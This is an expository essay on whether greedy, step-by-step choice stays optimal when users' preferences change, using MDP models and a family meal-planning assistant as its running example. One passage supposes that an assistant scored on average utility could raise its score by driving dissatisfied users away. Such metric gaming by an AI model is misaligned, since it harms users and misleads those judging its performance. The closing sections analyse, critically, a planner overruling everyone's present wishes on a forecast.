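# Whether choosing the best option at each step stays optimal when users' preferences change over time

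## What it means to choose well for people whose preferences change

Social choice theory, a branch of economics and philosophy, studies how to make decisions for a group based on its members' preferences. Its classic results concern a single decision for people whose preferences are fixed. Most real groups make repeated decisions, and their members' preferences change between them, sometimes because of earlier decisions.

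Software that chooses for groups routinely faces this problem. Oberoi (2026), in *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern*, describes CC, an experimental Google assistant that up to six members of a household can share. Among other chores, CC plans weekly meals, and it learns more about the family's habits with use. Suppose such an assistant picks one dish for Friday dinner every week. In September most of the household wants curry. By December two members have tired of it, one has turned vegetarian, and another has come to love Thai food because the assistant kept planning it. The assistant can pick whatever the household likes best each week, or it can plan ahead to the summer and accept a few unpopular Fridays now if they lead to better ones later.

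(Products come and go here. A similar tool, which OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) recommended for jobs like finding a restaurant to suit everyone's tastes, lasted less than a year: OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives July 9, 2026 as the start of its wind-down.)

Choosing the best option at each step, judged by the preferences people hold at that step, also gives the best result over the whole period if four conditions hold. The most important is that the choices do not themselves change what people later want. When a condition fails, this approach often does not give the best overall result.

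### Preferences, utilities and welfare

A preference compares two options. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, treat it as a state of mind, so someone prefers hiking to a film if she wants to hike more than she wants to watch the film. They also distinguish two ways in which preferences change. A person who stops ordering tuna after reading about mercury has learned something, and her underlying wish to eat healthily may not have changed. A person who simply stops liking tuna has undergone a deeper change, in what Strohmaier and Messerli call a fundamental preference. Some theorists doubt that the deeper kind of change ever happens and attribute all preference change to new information. The two kinds look the same to an assistant planning Friday's dinner, because tuna ranks lower either way.

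A preference profile is a record of every person's preferences over the available options at one moment. It can hold plain rankings, or it can hold utilities, which are numbers for how good each option is for each person. Utilities carry more information. Take three people choosing between curry and pasta:

| | Curry | Pasta |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 |
| Cleo | 3 | 5 |
| Sum | 15 | 14 |

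Pasta wins a vote by two to one, but curry wins when we add up how strongly each person feels, because Ana cares a great deal and the other two care only a little.

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks the options for a group from its members' preferences. The utilitarian rule is the one that adds up their utilities. If $U$ is the profile and $U_i(a)$ is the utility of option $a$ to person $i$, the welfare of $a$ is

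$$R(U,a) = \sum_i U_i(a).$$

Adding these numbers assumes that one person's gain can be measured against another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of level (Ana is at least as well off with curry as Ben is with pasta) from comparisons of units (Ana gains two and a half times as much from the switch as Ben loses). The utilitarian rule needs only the comparison of units. If we add 100 to both of Ben's numbers, curry still wins by one point, but if we double them instead, pasta wins by 19 to 18. Someone therefore has to decide how large a unit on Ben's scale is compared with a unit on Ana's.

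Economists have long disputed whether one person's welfare can be compared with another's. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, held that such comparisons have no meaning and worked with rankings alone. Amartya Sen later widened Arrow's framework to include richer information about welfare. Arrow's restriction is easier to accept for elections, where a ballot often gives only a ranking, than for a planner who must judge how well off people will be. An assistant planning a family's meals is more like the planner, but it still has to estimate welfare from what people say and do. A household's record of likes and refusals does not by itself show whose welfare depends more on the meals.

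### A model of repeated choice

Questions about a whole run of Fridays require a model of how one week leads to the next, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, transition probabilities, and a reward. The transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ next. The reward $R(s,a)$ measures how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the chances depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

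The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies welfare once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and weekly steps, a good dinner ten weeks from now counts about 35% as much as the same dinner tonight. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

In *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, Parkes and Procaccia applied Markov decision processes (MDPs) to group decisions. In their social choice MDP, each state is a preference profile and each action is one of the group's options. A policy therefore selects an option for each profile, just as a voting rule does. This let them use existing research on what makes a voting rule good or bad to evaluate policies.

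The running example is MoveOn, an American advocacy group with over five million members and a small staff, which repeatedly has to pick a cause to campaign for. Campaigning for a cause changes how members feel about it and about the alternatives, so the group makes its next choice under different preferences. In the model, each member's ranking of the options changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the member's current ranking and the option just chosen. Given that option, members' rankings change independently of one another.

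A simple example with three members and two options, x and y, shows how a group's choice can change its members' preferences. Whenever the group picks x, the first two members switch favourites, and the third, if she favours y, switches to x half of the time. Initially, the first member favours x and the other two favour y. If the group picks x, the first member then favours y, the second favours x, and the third is equally likely to favour either.

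With $m$ options and $n$ people, there are $(m!)^n$ possible preference profiles, so six people ranking three dishes already have 46,656. Parkes and Procaccia reduce this number by grouping people into types whose preferences shift in the same way. They then need to track only how many people of each type hold each ranking, regardless of who holds it. If all six diners are of one type, 462 cases remain. If the number of options and types is fixed and the reward doesn't depend on people's identities, a computer can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the group. They take the types and transition probabilities as given, and they admit that these are hard to build.

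Their reward can be almost anything. It might be 1 whenever the group picks an option that beats every other in a majority vote, and 0 otherwise. For a question about welfare that is too loose, and rankings alone do not provide the numbers to tighten it. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, replaced the rankings with utilities and took the utilitarian sum as the natural reward. They also gave an argument for it, by adapting a classic theorem. Suppose that the reward for x is higher than for y whenever everyone gets more from x; that the comparison of x with y depends only on people's utilities for x and y; that it survives stretching everybody's scale by the same factor, or shifting any one person's scale up or down; and that swapping names changes nothing. Then in every profile the reward must rank the options just as the utilitarian sum does. (The two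 pairs part ways over whether a policy may ever pick an option when everyone prefers another.)

### Fixed, step-wise and horizon-optimal policies

In this model the two ways of planning dinner become two formulas. The step-wise optimal policy, also called myopic or greedy, picks in every profile $U$ the option with the most welfare right now:

$$\pi_{\text{step}}(U) \in \arg\max_{a} R(U,a).$$

The horizon-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total, later effects included:

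$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R\big(U^t, \pi(U^t)\big)\right],$$

where $U^t$ is the profile after $t$ steps. For a limited period the sum simply stops at the last step. Richard Bellman's equation for the value $V(U)$ of being in profile $U$ shows where the two come apart:

$$V(U) = \max_a \left[ R(U,a) + \gamma \sum_{U'} P(U'|U,a)\, V(U') \right].$$

The first term in the brackets is welfare today, and the second is the discounted value of the state that today's choice leads to. Dropping the second term gives the step-wise policy.

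Planning ahead also makes the choice depend more on the size of the rewards. Kulkarni and Neth's conditions settle only how the reward ranks the options within one profile, so the square root of the utilitarian sum satisfies them as well as the sum itself. A step-wise policy picks the same option under either reward, but a horizon-optimal policy may not. For example, without discounting, a plan that yields welfare of 10 and then 0 beats one that yields 6 and then 3 by 10 to 9 on the plain sums, but loses by about 4.2 to 3.2 on the square roots. Shifting Ben's scale didn't affect the choice of a single dinner, but it can affect the choice of plan if the shift applies only after his tastes have changed, because it raises or lowers the reward in the profiles with his new tastes.

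The single discount factor is a simplification too. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies an AI agent acting for several people who each discount the future at their own rate, and defines welfare as the sum of their separately discounted payoffs.

The step-wise policy is easy to confuse with a fixed policy, which is based on users' preferences at one date and never updated. Suppose an assistant has ten users and two options, x and y, and each user gets 1 from her favourite and 0 from the other. At launch, seven users prefer x, but from the second week on only four do. The fixed policy keeps choosing x and serves four people a week, while the step-wise policy switches to y and serves six. Over ten weeks, including the launch week, the fixed policy satisfies 43 requests and the step-wise policy satisfies 61.

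The fixed policy fails here because it is out of date, and fixing it would not require foresight. Foresight would matter if, for example, three users had turned away from x because they were tired of getting it. The step-wise policy would adjust only after their preferences had changed, whereas a horizon-optimal policy would have taken their eventual boredom into account before giving them x for the first time.

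These policies also differ in what the decision-maker must know. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), which studies groups that elect a winner in each of many rounds, classifies rules by the information they use. An online rule uses only the profiles seen so far, a semi-online rule also uses the number of rounds, and an offline rule may use every profile, including future ones. A step-wise policy is an extreme online rule because it uses only today's profile. A horizon-optimal policy in an MDP needs the transition probabilities, meaning a decent forecast of how people will change under each option, though not exact knowledge of the future. Such a forecast may be hard to make for a family's taste in food.

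### Where the change comes from

Preferences can drift for reasons that have nothing to do with the decision-maker. In the model, independent drift means $P(U'|U,a)$ is the same for every action $a$. The temporal voting work just mentioned assumes this kind of drift, since each round's preference profile is fixed in advance, regardless of who won the earlier rounds.

There is decent evidence that people's everyday preferences change like this. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, participants named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again at the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 events with full ratings, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Because the participants had planned these events themselves,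 an assistant would have faced these changes whatever it had been offering them.

An assistant might well miss a change in a user's preferences. Li and colleagues gave 25 AI models six months of conversation with simulated users whose preferences shifted after a life event, then asked which reply would suit the user now. All 25 chose the reply that fit the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. An assistant with this weakness can aim for the step-wise policy and end up close to the fixed one.

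Induced drift is change that depends on what the decision-maker chose, as with MoveOn's causes or the diner who learned to love Thai food. The transition probabilities therefore differ between actions. The two kinds of drift are hard to tell apart in practice because they differ in what would have happened under other choices, and the assistant sees only the history it produced. If the number of people who support x falls from seven to four, x may have bored people, or they may have left x anyway.

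The profile can also change when no one's preferences do, because people join or leave. When a child leaves for university, for example, the household's favourite dish may change. Parkes and Procaccia distinguish this case from their own model, which keeps the same members throughout. Unlike drift, a change in membership alters the number of terms in the welfare sum, so total and average utility can move differently. Suppose six of ten users are satisfied, with utility 1, and the other four have utility 0. If those four quit, total utility stays at six while average utility rises from 0.6 to 1. An assistant judged by average utility could therefore improve its score by driving dissatisfied users away.

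When users can leave, the policy that chooses the best option at each step can differ from the one that is best over the whole horizon, even if preferences never change. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies a recommender system whose users leave for good after the first item they dislike. Welfare is the average number of items a user likes before leaving. In the paper's example, users are split evenly between two types, and the system recommends items from two categories without knowing a user's type. The first type likes category 1 with probability 0.95 and category 2 with probability 0.79. The second type likes category 1 with probability 0.1 and category 2 with probability 0.81.

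On the first recommendation, category 2 is clearly better, with an 80% chance of pleasing a random user against 52.5% for category 1. The step-wise policy therefore recommends category 2 every time and gets 4.01 likes per user. The optimal policy always recommends category 1 and gets 9.55. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases the ratio between the two can be arbitrarily large. The gain here comes entirely from users of the first type, who stay for 19 liked items on average, up from fewer than 4. Users of the second type go from more than 4 to about 0.1, since nine in ten of them dislike the first item and leave.

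## When the best choice at each step is also the best over time

Under independent drift, the transition probabilities are the same for every dish the assistant might serve, so we can write them as $P(U'|U)$, without the $a$. Bellman's equation becomes

$$V(U) = \max_a \left[ R(U,a) + \gamma \sum_{U'} P(U'|U)\, V(U') \right] = \max_a R(U,a) + \gamma \sum_{U'} P(U'|U)\, V(U').$$

The second term adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot change which option is best. The dish that gives the most welfare tonight is therefore also the best choice over the long run, and the step-wise policy is optimal over the whole horizon.

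The step-wise policy is optimal over time if the assistant's decisions don't affect the sequence of profiles $U^0, U^1, U^2, \dots$. The drift can be fast or erratic, and it need not follow a Markov process. The total to maximise is $\sum_t \gamma^t R(U^t, a_t)$, and each decision $a_t$ appears in exactly one term. No term can exceed $\gamma^t \max_a R(U^t,a)$, and the step-wise policy reaches that limit at every step, so even a planner who knew all the future profiles could do no better.

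Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024) make the same observation in *Temporal Elections* about groups, such as friends on a two-week trip who declare in advance which restaurants they approve of for each meal. The group gets the most total approvals by picking the most approved restaurant for each meal. Under this rule, nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, but it can be very unfair. If 51% of the group always wants one cuisine and 49% always wants another, the 49% never get their way.

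Under independent drift, the same choices are best whether the discount factor is 0.5 or 0.99. They are also best for both the utilitarian sum and its square root, because only the ranking of options within each profile matters. Shifting Ben's scale after his tastes change has no effect. Parkes and Procaccia disagree with Kulkarni and Neth over the unanimity condition, but their disagreement does not matter here because the step-wise policy never picks an option when everyone prefers another.

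Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns a policy by trial and error, use a more general version of this idea. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, split the state into an exogenous part $x$, which evolves by itself, and an endogenous part $e$, which actions can affect:

$$P(e',x'|e,x,a) = P(x'|x)\,P(e'|x,e,a).$$

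In a mobile phone network, for instance, the planner can change the network's settings but has little effect on customer demand, which is largely exogenous. If part of the reward depends only on the exogenous state $x$, that part has the same value over time under every policy, so the planner can leave it out and still find an optimal policy.

Planning may still be necessary even when users' choices don't affect their preferences. A household's tastes could be entirely exogenous while its monthly food budget is endogenous, since each dinner uses some of it. The best dinner on the first Friday may then be one that leaves money for later Fridays. If nothing is endogenous, the household can always choose the best dinner one at a time.

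### The four conditions

The proof rests on four conditions:

1. Decisions leave later preferences, later options and membership unchanged. Otherwise the second term in Bellman's equation differs between options, and an option that is worse today can win because of where it leads.
2. Welfare is a sum over steps, with one discount factor for everyone. Otherwise the total may not split into separate terms for separate decisions, or the terms may weight people differently from $R$.
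3. The assistant knows the current profile, or learns about it equally well whatever it chooses. Otherwise today's choice affects what the assistant will know later, and that knowledge has a value of its own.
4. Each step counts by the preferences people hold at that step. Otherwise the step-wise policy maximises the wrong quantity, since $R(U^t,a)$ is no longer what dinner $t$ contributes to the total.

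Changes in who uses a platform are easy to overlook, but they can reduce welfare even when nobody's tastes change. Keinan and Ben-Porat's recommender lost more than half of the achievable welfare because disappointed users left. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (2025) finds a similar problem on platforms that connect viewers with content providers. A greedy policy gives most of the exposure to a few providers, others leave, and viewers eventually have less to choose from. The paper divides the loss into "policy regret", from choosing badly for the current population, and "population regret", from having a worse population than the optimal policy would have built. The greedy policy minimises only policy regret. In the paper's linear case, it is guaranteed to be optimal only if population growth brings the same gain in every group of providers.

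The requirement that users share a discount factor matters even if the assistant influences no one. Suppose Ana halves the weight of a dinner for each week of delay, while Ben reduces it by a tenth. A dinner five weeks away then has a weight of 0.03 for Ana and 0.59 for Ben. The plan with the highest total gives Ben's tastes about 19 times the weight of Ana's that week, whereas the step-wise policy weights them equally. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) proved from a set of axioms that no Markovian reward can combine objectives with different discount factors, so the combined reward must depend on the past. Many goals that are not sums, such as maximizing the worst-off diner's total, also require a reward that depends on the past.

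Learning is harder to judge, because an assistant rarely knows the profile exactly. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies planners who have to learn about an outside process, such as customer demand. Their actions don't affect the process, so a single record of it is enough to work out how any policy would have performed. If a planner always acts on the current best estimate and never experiments, the total shortfall over $K$ episodes grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. But the planner must already know the reward function and how actions change the endogenous state. Liang and colleagues prove that if either is unknown, any method that never experiments will have some problems on which its total shortfall grows in proportion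 to $K$.

A household assistant could be in either position. If everyone rates all the dishes on Thursday, the assistant learns the same amount whatever it plans for Friday. If it sees only how people react to the dish they ate, it can get stuck on a worse choice. Suppose it tries curry and Thai food once each, and the family happens to dislike that Thai dinner but enjoys the curry. An assistant that picks the dish with the highest average score may never plan Thai food again, even if the family would usually have preferred it.

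Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when a greedy learner reliably succeeds for people whose tastes stay fixed, if the learner has a finite list of possible patterns of scores. It does so only if the true average score of each inferior option is enough to reveal that the option is inferior. Suppose curry averages 0.5 and Thai food 0.8. If the assistant knows that the two averages add up to 1.3, serving curry will eventually reveal that Thai food is better. If it thinks Thai food might average 0.3, serving curry can't rule that out. Slivkins and colleagues show that the greedy learner then has some chance, possibly a very small one, of serving curry forever.

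### How much a little influence can cost

Strict independence is unlikely to hold for an assistant that plans a family's dinners for years. But if its choices affect later preferences only slightly, we can bound how much the step-wise policy loses.

Let $d$ be the largest total variation distance between the next-profile probabilities under any two options. Total variation distance is the biggest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If choosing curry instead of pasta raises the chance that Ben turns vegetarian by next week from 3% to 4%, and changes nothing else, the distance is 0.01.

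In any profile, the step-wise choice gives at least as much welfare today as the optimal choice, so it can be worse only in the second term of Bellman's equation. Switching between the two choices moves a probability of at most $d$ from one set of profiles to another. This changes the expected value of the next profile by at most $d$ times the range of $V$, meaning the gap between the best profile's value and the worst's. Making the step-wise choice once and acting optimally afterwards therefore costs at most $\gamma\, d \cdot \text{range}(V)$. The step-wise policy can repeat this mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of the mistakes gives

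$$V(U) - V_{\text{step}}(U) \le \frac{\gamma\, d \cdot \text{range}(V)}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $d = 0$ the loss is zero, as the proof for independent drift requires.

Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, derived a related bound that Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate. For a planner who ignores the future completely, it comes to

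$$V(U) - V_{\text{step}}(U) \le \frac{\gamma\, d\, \rho}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-d))},$$

where $\rho$ is the gap between profiles in the most welfare available at a single step. This version is easier to use because it does not require solving for $V$. The idea behind it is that after $k$ steps the optimal and step-wise policies have led to different profiles with probability at most $1-(1-d)^k$, and each step spent in a worse profile costs at most $\rho$.

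A small $d$ is less reassuring than it looks. Let the discount factor be 0.99. In profile A the household gets nothing from any dinner. In profile B it gets 1 per step for ever, which is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Serving Ethiopian food in A has a 1% chance per step of moving the household to B, and no other dish has any chance. The value of serving Ethiopian food until it works satisfies

$$V_A = 0.99\,(0.01 \times 100 + 0.99\, V_A),$$

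so $V_A$ is about 49.7. Now suppose that in A pasta gives 0.0001 more welfare than Ethiopian food. The step-wise policy serves pasta for ever and collects 0.01 in total. Both bounds also come to about 49.7 here, so neither can be tightened without further assumptions.

The cost depends on how $d$ compares with $1-\gamma$. Keeping the 1% chance and changing only the discount factor gives:

| Discount factor | Value of B | Optimum from A | Optimum as a share of B |
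|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 909 | 91% |

The move to B takes 100 steps on average. A planner with a discount factor of 0.5 gives almost no weight to rewards that far off, while one with a discount factor of 0.999 would wait for them.

Short-sighted planning has some merit when forecasts are poor. Lefebvre and Durand point out that, with limited data, a planner who looks less far ahead can end up with a better policy, because errors in the estimated transition probabilities affect it less. In this example, at a discount factor of 0.9, the step-wise policy loses at most 8% of the best profile's value, and planning around a bad guess about how tastes will change could easily lose more.

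The assistant may also have trouble telling whether it has any influence. If it served Ethiopian food 100 times, it would still have a 37% chance of seeing no change. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a health app that decides a few times a day whether to encourage its user to take a walk. Too many messages might make her ignore the app, or her response might depend only on the weather and her work schedule. The paper's algorithm starts with a prior probability that actions have no effect on later states and updates it as data come in. Before each episode, it chooses at random between a step-wise method and one that plans ahead, with the odds set by this probability. In simulations, it did better than planning methods when actions had no later effects, and it learned the optimal policy when they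 did. However, someone who starts out nearly certain that the assistant has no influence will need a lot of evidence to notice a 1% effect.

### Static rules that stay optimal under induced drift

Independent drift is sufficient for the step-wise policy to be optimal, but it isn't necessary. Operations researchers have long looked for problems in which decisions affect the future but a planner can still find the best policy by solving a one-step problem. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave three main conditions under which this works: the reward is the sum of a state term and an action term, $K(s) + L(a)$; the next state depends on the action but not on the current state; and the planner can repeat the best action of the one-step problem forever.

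Under these conditions, an action's only later effect is on the next state's term, so we can credit that effect to the action immediately. The planner then repeats whichever action maximises

$$L(a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|a)\,K(s').$$

Sobel calls such a solution myopic, but it differs from the step-wise policy defined here, which maximises $L(a)$ alone. *A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”* later showed by example that the conditions need to be somewhat stronger. Further work, including *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models* (Sobel, 1990) and *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes*, extended the approach to fish farming, advertising, revenue management and investment.

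Sobel's 1981 conditions are a poor fit for preferences. If welfare had the form $K(U) + L(a)$, as they require, the welfare difference between curry and pasta would be the same in every profile, so nobody's tastes would affect the choice.

Boutilier and Procaccia, in *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability*, found a case that does involve preferences. They began with voting rules that elect the option closest to unanimous support, where closeness measures how far voters' rankings would have to change for everyone to put that option first. They then built a social choice MDP in which rankings really do change in this way. When the group picks $x$, members who already rank it first stay as they are. Each of the others independently either keeps her ranking or jumps to the nearest ranking with $x$ on top. If that ranking is at distance $c$ from her own, the probability that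 she jumps is

$$p = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{c} - (1-\gamma)\right).$$

Welfare at each step is the number of people who rank the chosen option first. Boutilier and Procaccia set the jump probability so that the expected discounted welfare lost before a member ranks the chosen option first equals that member's distance $c$. With $n$ members, always picking $x$ therefore gives an expected discounted welfare of $n/(1-\gamma)$ minus the sum of their distances. They proved that the optimal policies of this MDP are exactly the voting rules that minimise this sum in every profile, provided that $\gamma > 1 - 1/D$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two rankings. Suitable distances yield plurality, which elects the option with the most first places, and the Borda count, which gives more points for higher places.

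These two rules can differ with just five diners and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose three diners rank curry first, pasta second and tacos last, while the other two rank pasta first, tacos second and curry last. Under the Borda distance, a diner is at distance 2 from her second choice and 4 from her last, so her probability of coming to like them is 44% and 17% per step, respectively. Curry pleases three people tonight and has a long-run value of $50 - 2 \times 4 = 42$. Pasta pleases only two tonight, but its long-run value is $50 - 3 \times 2 = 44$ because the curry lovers come to like it quickly. The step-wise policy therefore serves curry, while the horizon-optimal policy serves pasta, which also wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6.

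Under the plurality distance, everyone who doesn't rank the chosen dish first is at distance 2 and comes to favor it at the same rate. Since all options win people over equally well, the one with the most supporters today keeps its lead. Curry is then worth 46 and pasta 44, so choosing the best dish at each step is also optimal over the whole horizon, even though every dinner changes people's tastes.

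Boutilier and Procaccia present their result as a proof of concept, and it relies on very specific assumptions about how preferences change. Everyone's preferences follow the same transition probabilities, and people always come to favor an option eventually if it is repeated. The model therefore leaves out cases where people tire of an option through repetition.

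## When today's decision changes tomorrow's preferences

The step-wise policy can perform badly when one option leads to a better profile than another. A deterministic example with three users and two options, x and y, is enough to show this. All three users start in profile A and stay there as long as the assistant chooses x. If it chooses y even once, they all move to profile B permanently.

| | x | y |
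|---|---|---|
| Profile A | 2 each, 6 in total | 1 each, 3 in total |
| Profile B | 2 each, 6 in total | 5 each, 15 in total |

In profile A the step-wise policy picks x, because 6 is more than 3. The users then stay in A, so it picks x again, and so on for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, and with each step judged by the preferences held at that step, choosing x for ever and choosing y for ever are worth

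$$V_x = \frac{6}{1-0.9} = 60, \qquad V_y = 3 + \frac{0.9 \times 15}{1-0.9} = 138.$$

This counts the satisfaction of profile B in full although the assistant itself brought that profile about, which not everyone would accept.

For a general discount factor, y wins if

$$3 + \frac{15\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{6}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\gamma$ gives $3 + 12\gamma > 6$, so y is better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 1/4. All three users prefer x at the first step, but x is the better choice over time only if the planner gives each step less than a quarter of the weight of the one before. At $\gamma = 0.9$, choosing x once and then switching to y gives $6 + 0.9 \times 138 = 130.2$, which is 7.8 less than switching at once.

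The step-wise policy loses 78 here, close to the maximum loss of 81 under the bound from Jiang, Singh and Tewari. In that bound, $d = 1$ because the next profile depends entirely on the choice, and $\rho = 9$ because the most welfare available at a single step is 6 in A and 15 in B. The actual loss is 3 below the bound because y gives 3 less welfare at the first step than the step-wise choice.

Trying y can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to change users' tastes. Suppose y moves the users to B with probability $p$ each time. Choosing y gives up 3 today, but if the users move, they start the next step in a profile worth 150 instead of 60, a discounted gain of $0.9 \times 90 = 81$. Trying y is therefore worthwhile whenever $81p > 3$, or when $p$ exceeds 1/27 (about 4%).

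### What the utilitarian conditions settle

The calculation adds utilities across people and then adds the totals across steps. Kulkarni and Neth give good reasons for adding across people, but much weaker ones for adding across steps. Their theorems assume the four conditions on the reward listed earlier: Pareto (an option that gives everyone more gets a higher reward), independence of irrelevant alternatives, invariance (to shifting one person's utility scale or stretching everyone's by the same factor) and anonymity.

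Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers published the original theorem, which covers single decisions, in 1977. It also requires a complete, transitive ranking for every possible profile. A reward function meets these extra requirements automatically because it assigns a number to each option in each profile.

In Kulkarni and Neth's version, a reward meets the four conditions if and only if it agrees with the utilitarian ranking. Most of this result follows from the invariance condition. Each person's scale may shift up or down independently, so only their gain or loss between x and y can matter. All scales stretch by the same factor and names make no difference, so a unit of gain counts the same whoever receives it.

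A reward can agree with this ranking without being the sum itself. Any reward of the form $f\left(\sum_i U_i(a)\right)$ qualifies if $f$ is strictly increasing, and Kulkarni and Neth call such rewards quasi-utilitarian. A policy is long-run quasi-utilitarian if, from every starting profile, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t f\left(\sum_i U_i^t\big(\pi(U^t)\big)\right)\right].$$

Their final theorem states that if the value function obeys Bellman's equation and the reward meets the four conditions, the optimal policies are exactly the long-run quasi-utilitarian ones. Discounting enters this result through Bellman's equation, an assumption that the four conditions don't imply.

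The choice of $f$ can change which plan is better, as the square root did earlier. The square root shrinks large totals more than small ones, so a sacrifice today is harder to make up for later.

In the three-user example, y beats x when

$$\gamma > \frac{f(6)-f(3)}{f(15)-f(3)}.$$

The plain sum gives a threshold of 1/4, and the square root gives about 0.34. If $f$ is increasing, $f(6)$ can lie anywhere between $f(3)$ and $f(15)$, so the threshold can be any number between 0 and 1. So for any discount factor, some reward that meets all four conditions favours x for ever, and another favours y.

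The conditions are weaker still. Kulkarni and Neth treat agreement with the utilitarian ranking as equivalent to having a single function $f$, but the conditions only compare options within one profile. A reward that equals the plain sum in profile A and a tenth of the sum in profile B also meets them. Under that reward, y for ever is worth 16.5, far less than x. The gap would close if we also required options that give every person the same utilities to earn the same reward, even when they occur in different profiles. But that means comparing people's satisfaction before and after their tastes have changed, which is a much bigger assumption than anything the original four conditions require.

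### Whether a planner may overrule everyone

Since all three users prefer x in profile A, the unanimity condition rules out y there. The best policy that respects the condition always picks x and gets 60, which is 78 less than the 138 possible without it. Parkes and Procaccia would accept that loss. They regard the condition as self-evidently desirable at every step, and expect that MoveOn's members would be "outraged" if the group backed one cause when they all preferred another. Kulkarni and Neth reject the condition when the goal is long-run welfare, but say it may suit other settings, such as a sequence of votes.

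Parkes and Procaccia's main algorithm finds the best policy that obeys a local condition. They call a condition local if it lists the permitted options for each profile, whatever the policy does in other profiles. The algorithm gives every forbidden choice a reward of minus infinity and then solves the MDP as usual, which produces the best permitted policy from every starting profile. If neither the condition nor the reward depends on people's names, the algorithm can still group profiles as before, so it stays fast.

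The same method handles stricter local conditions, such as Condorcet consistency, which requires the group to choose any option that beats every other in a majority vote. With two options and an odd number of members, such an option always exists, so the planner has no choice to make.

Some familiar conditions are not local. One requires every option to win in at least one profile, and another forbids a dictator, meaning a member whose favourite wins in every profile. Under such conditions, the best policy can depend on where the group starts. If the staff earn a reward only when their favourite cause wins, but every cause must win in some profile, they will prefer to choose the other causes in profiles the group is unlikely to reach. Parkes and Procaccia's algorithms search the profiles where the policy might make these exceptions, trying one from each set of profiles and splitting the sets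 just enough to single it out. Ruling out dictators is often easy. If two members are of the same type, a policy that treats them alike cannot always follow one of them, because they want different things in some profiles. The search therefore needs to check only members who share their type with no one else.

The case for imposing unanimity is strongest when the reward doesn't measure the members' welfare. In Parkes and Procaccia's model, the designer may have a favourite option, or a product to promote, and earn a reward only when the group picks it. Without constraints, the best policy for the designer always picks that option, so the unanimity condition protects the members. A planner who knows only the members' rankings also cannot make Kulkarni and Neth's argument, because rankings don't show whether a small loss for everyone today leads to a large gain later. Finally, members may leave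 a group that overrules all of them at once. Parkes and Procaccia note that scientists who share computing resources need reasons to stay in the collaboration.

Kulkarni and Neth defend their approach by arguing that the Pareto principle can apply to the reward or to the policy. Their reward satisfies it, because x earns more than y in profile A, where everyone prefers x. They see no reason for the policy to satisfy it as well when y leads to much higher rewards later. The three-user example supports them more strongly than a comparison of totals suggests, because every user does better with y in the long run. Each gets a discounted 20 if x is always chosen and 46 if y is always chosen. A Pareto principle applied to whole courses of action would therefore require y, even though the unanimity condition rules it out in profile A.

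But maximizing the sum can mean overruling everyone even when most of them never benefit. Change profile B so that y gives 15 to one user and nothing to the other two. The totals are the same as before, so choosing y for ever is still worth 138, but one user gets 136 of that. The other two get 1 each, when x would have given them 20 each. All three wanted x at the first step, and x was in fact better for two of them. The assistant could tell each user in the original example that she herself would be better off with y, but it can offer these two only a higher total. Overriding what everyone wants now needs a justification beyond the total, such as their consent or their own later good.

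Whether the users have reason to be outraged when the planner chooses y depends on what their preference for x means. If it only means that they enjoy x more today, they might agree to y once they understood where it leads, and would have little reason for outrage. If they understand this and still want x, overruling them is justified only if they are mistaken about their own lives or the planner has the authority to decide for them. Either justification is especially weak when it rests on a forecast. At a discount factor of 0.9, a planner who maximises the sum would overrule all three users for a 4% chance of changing their tastes.

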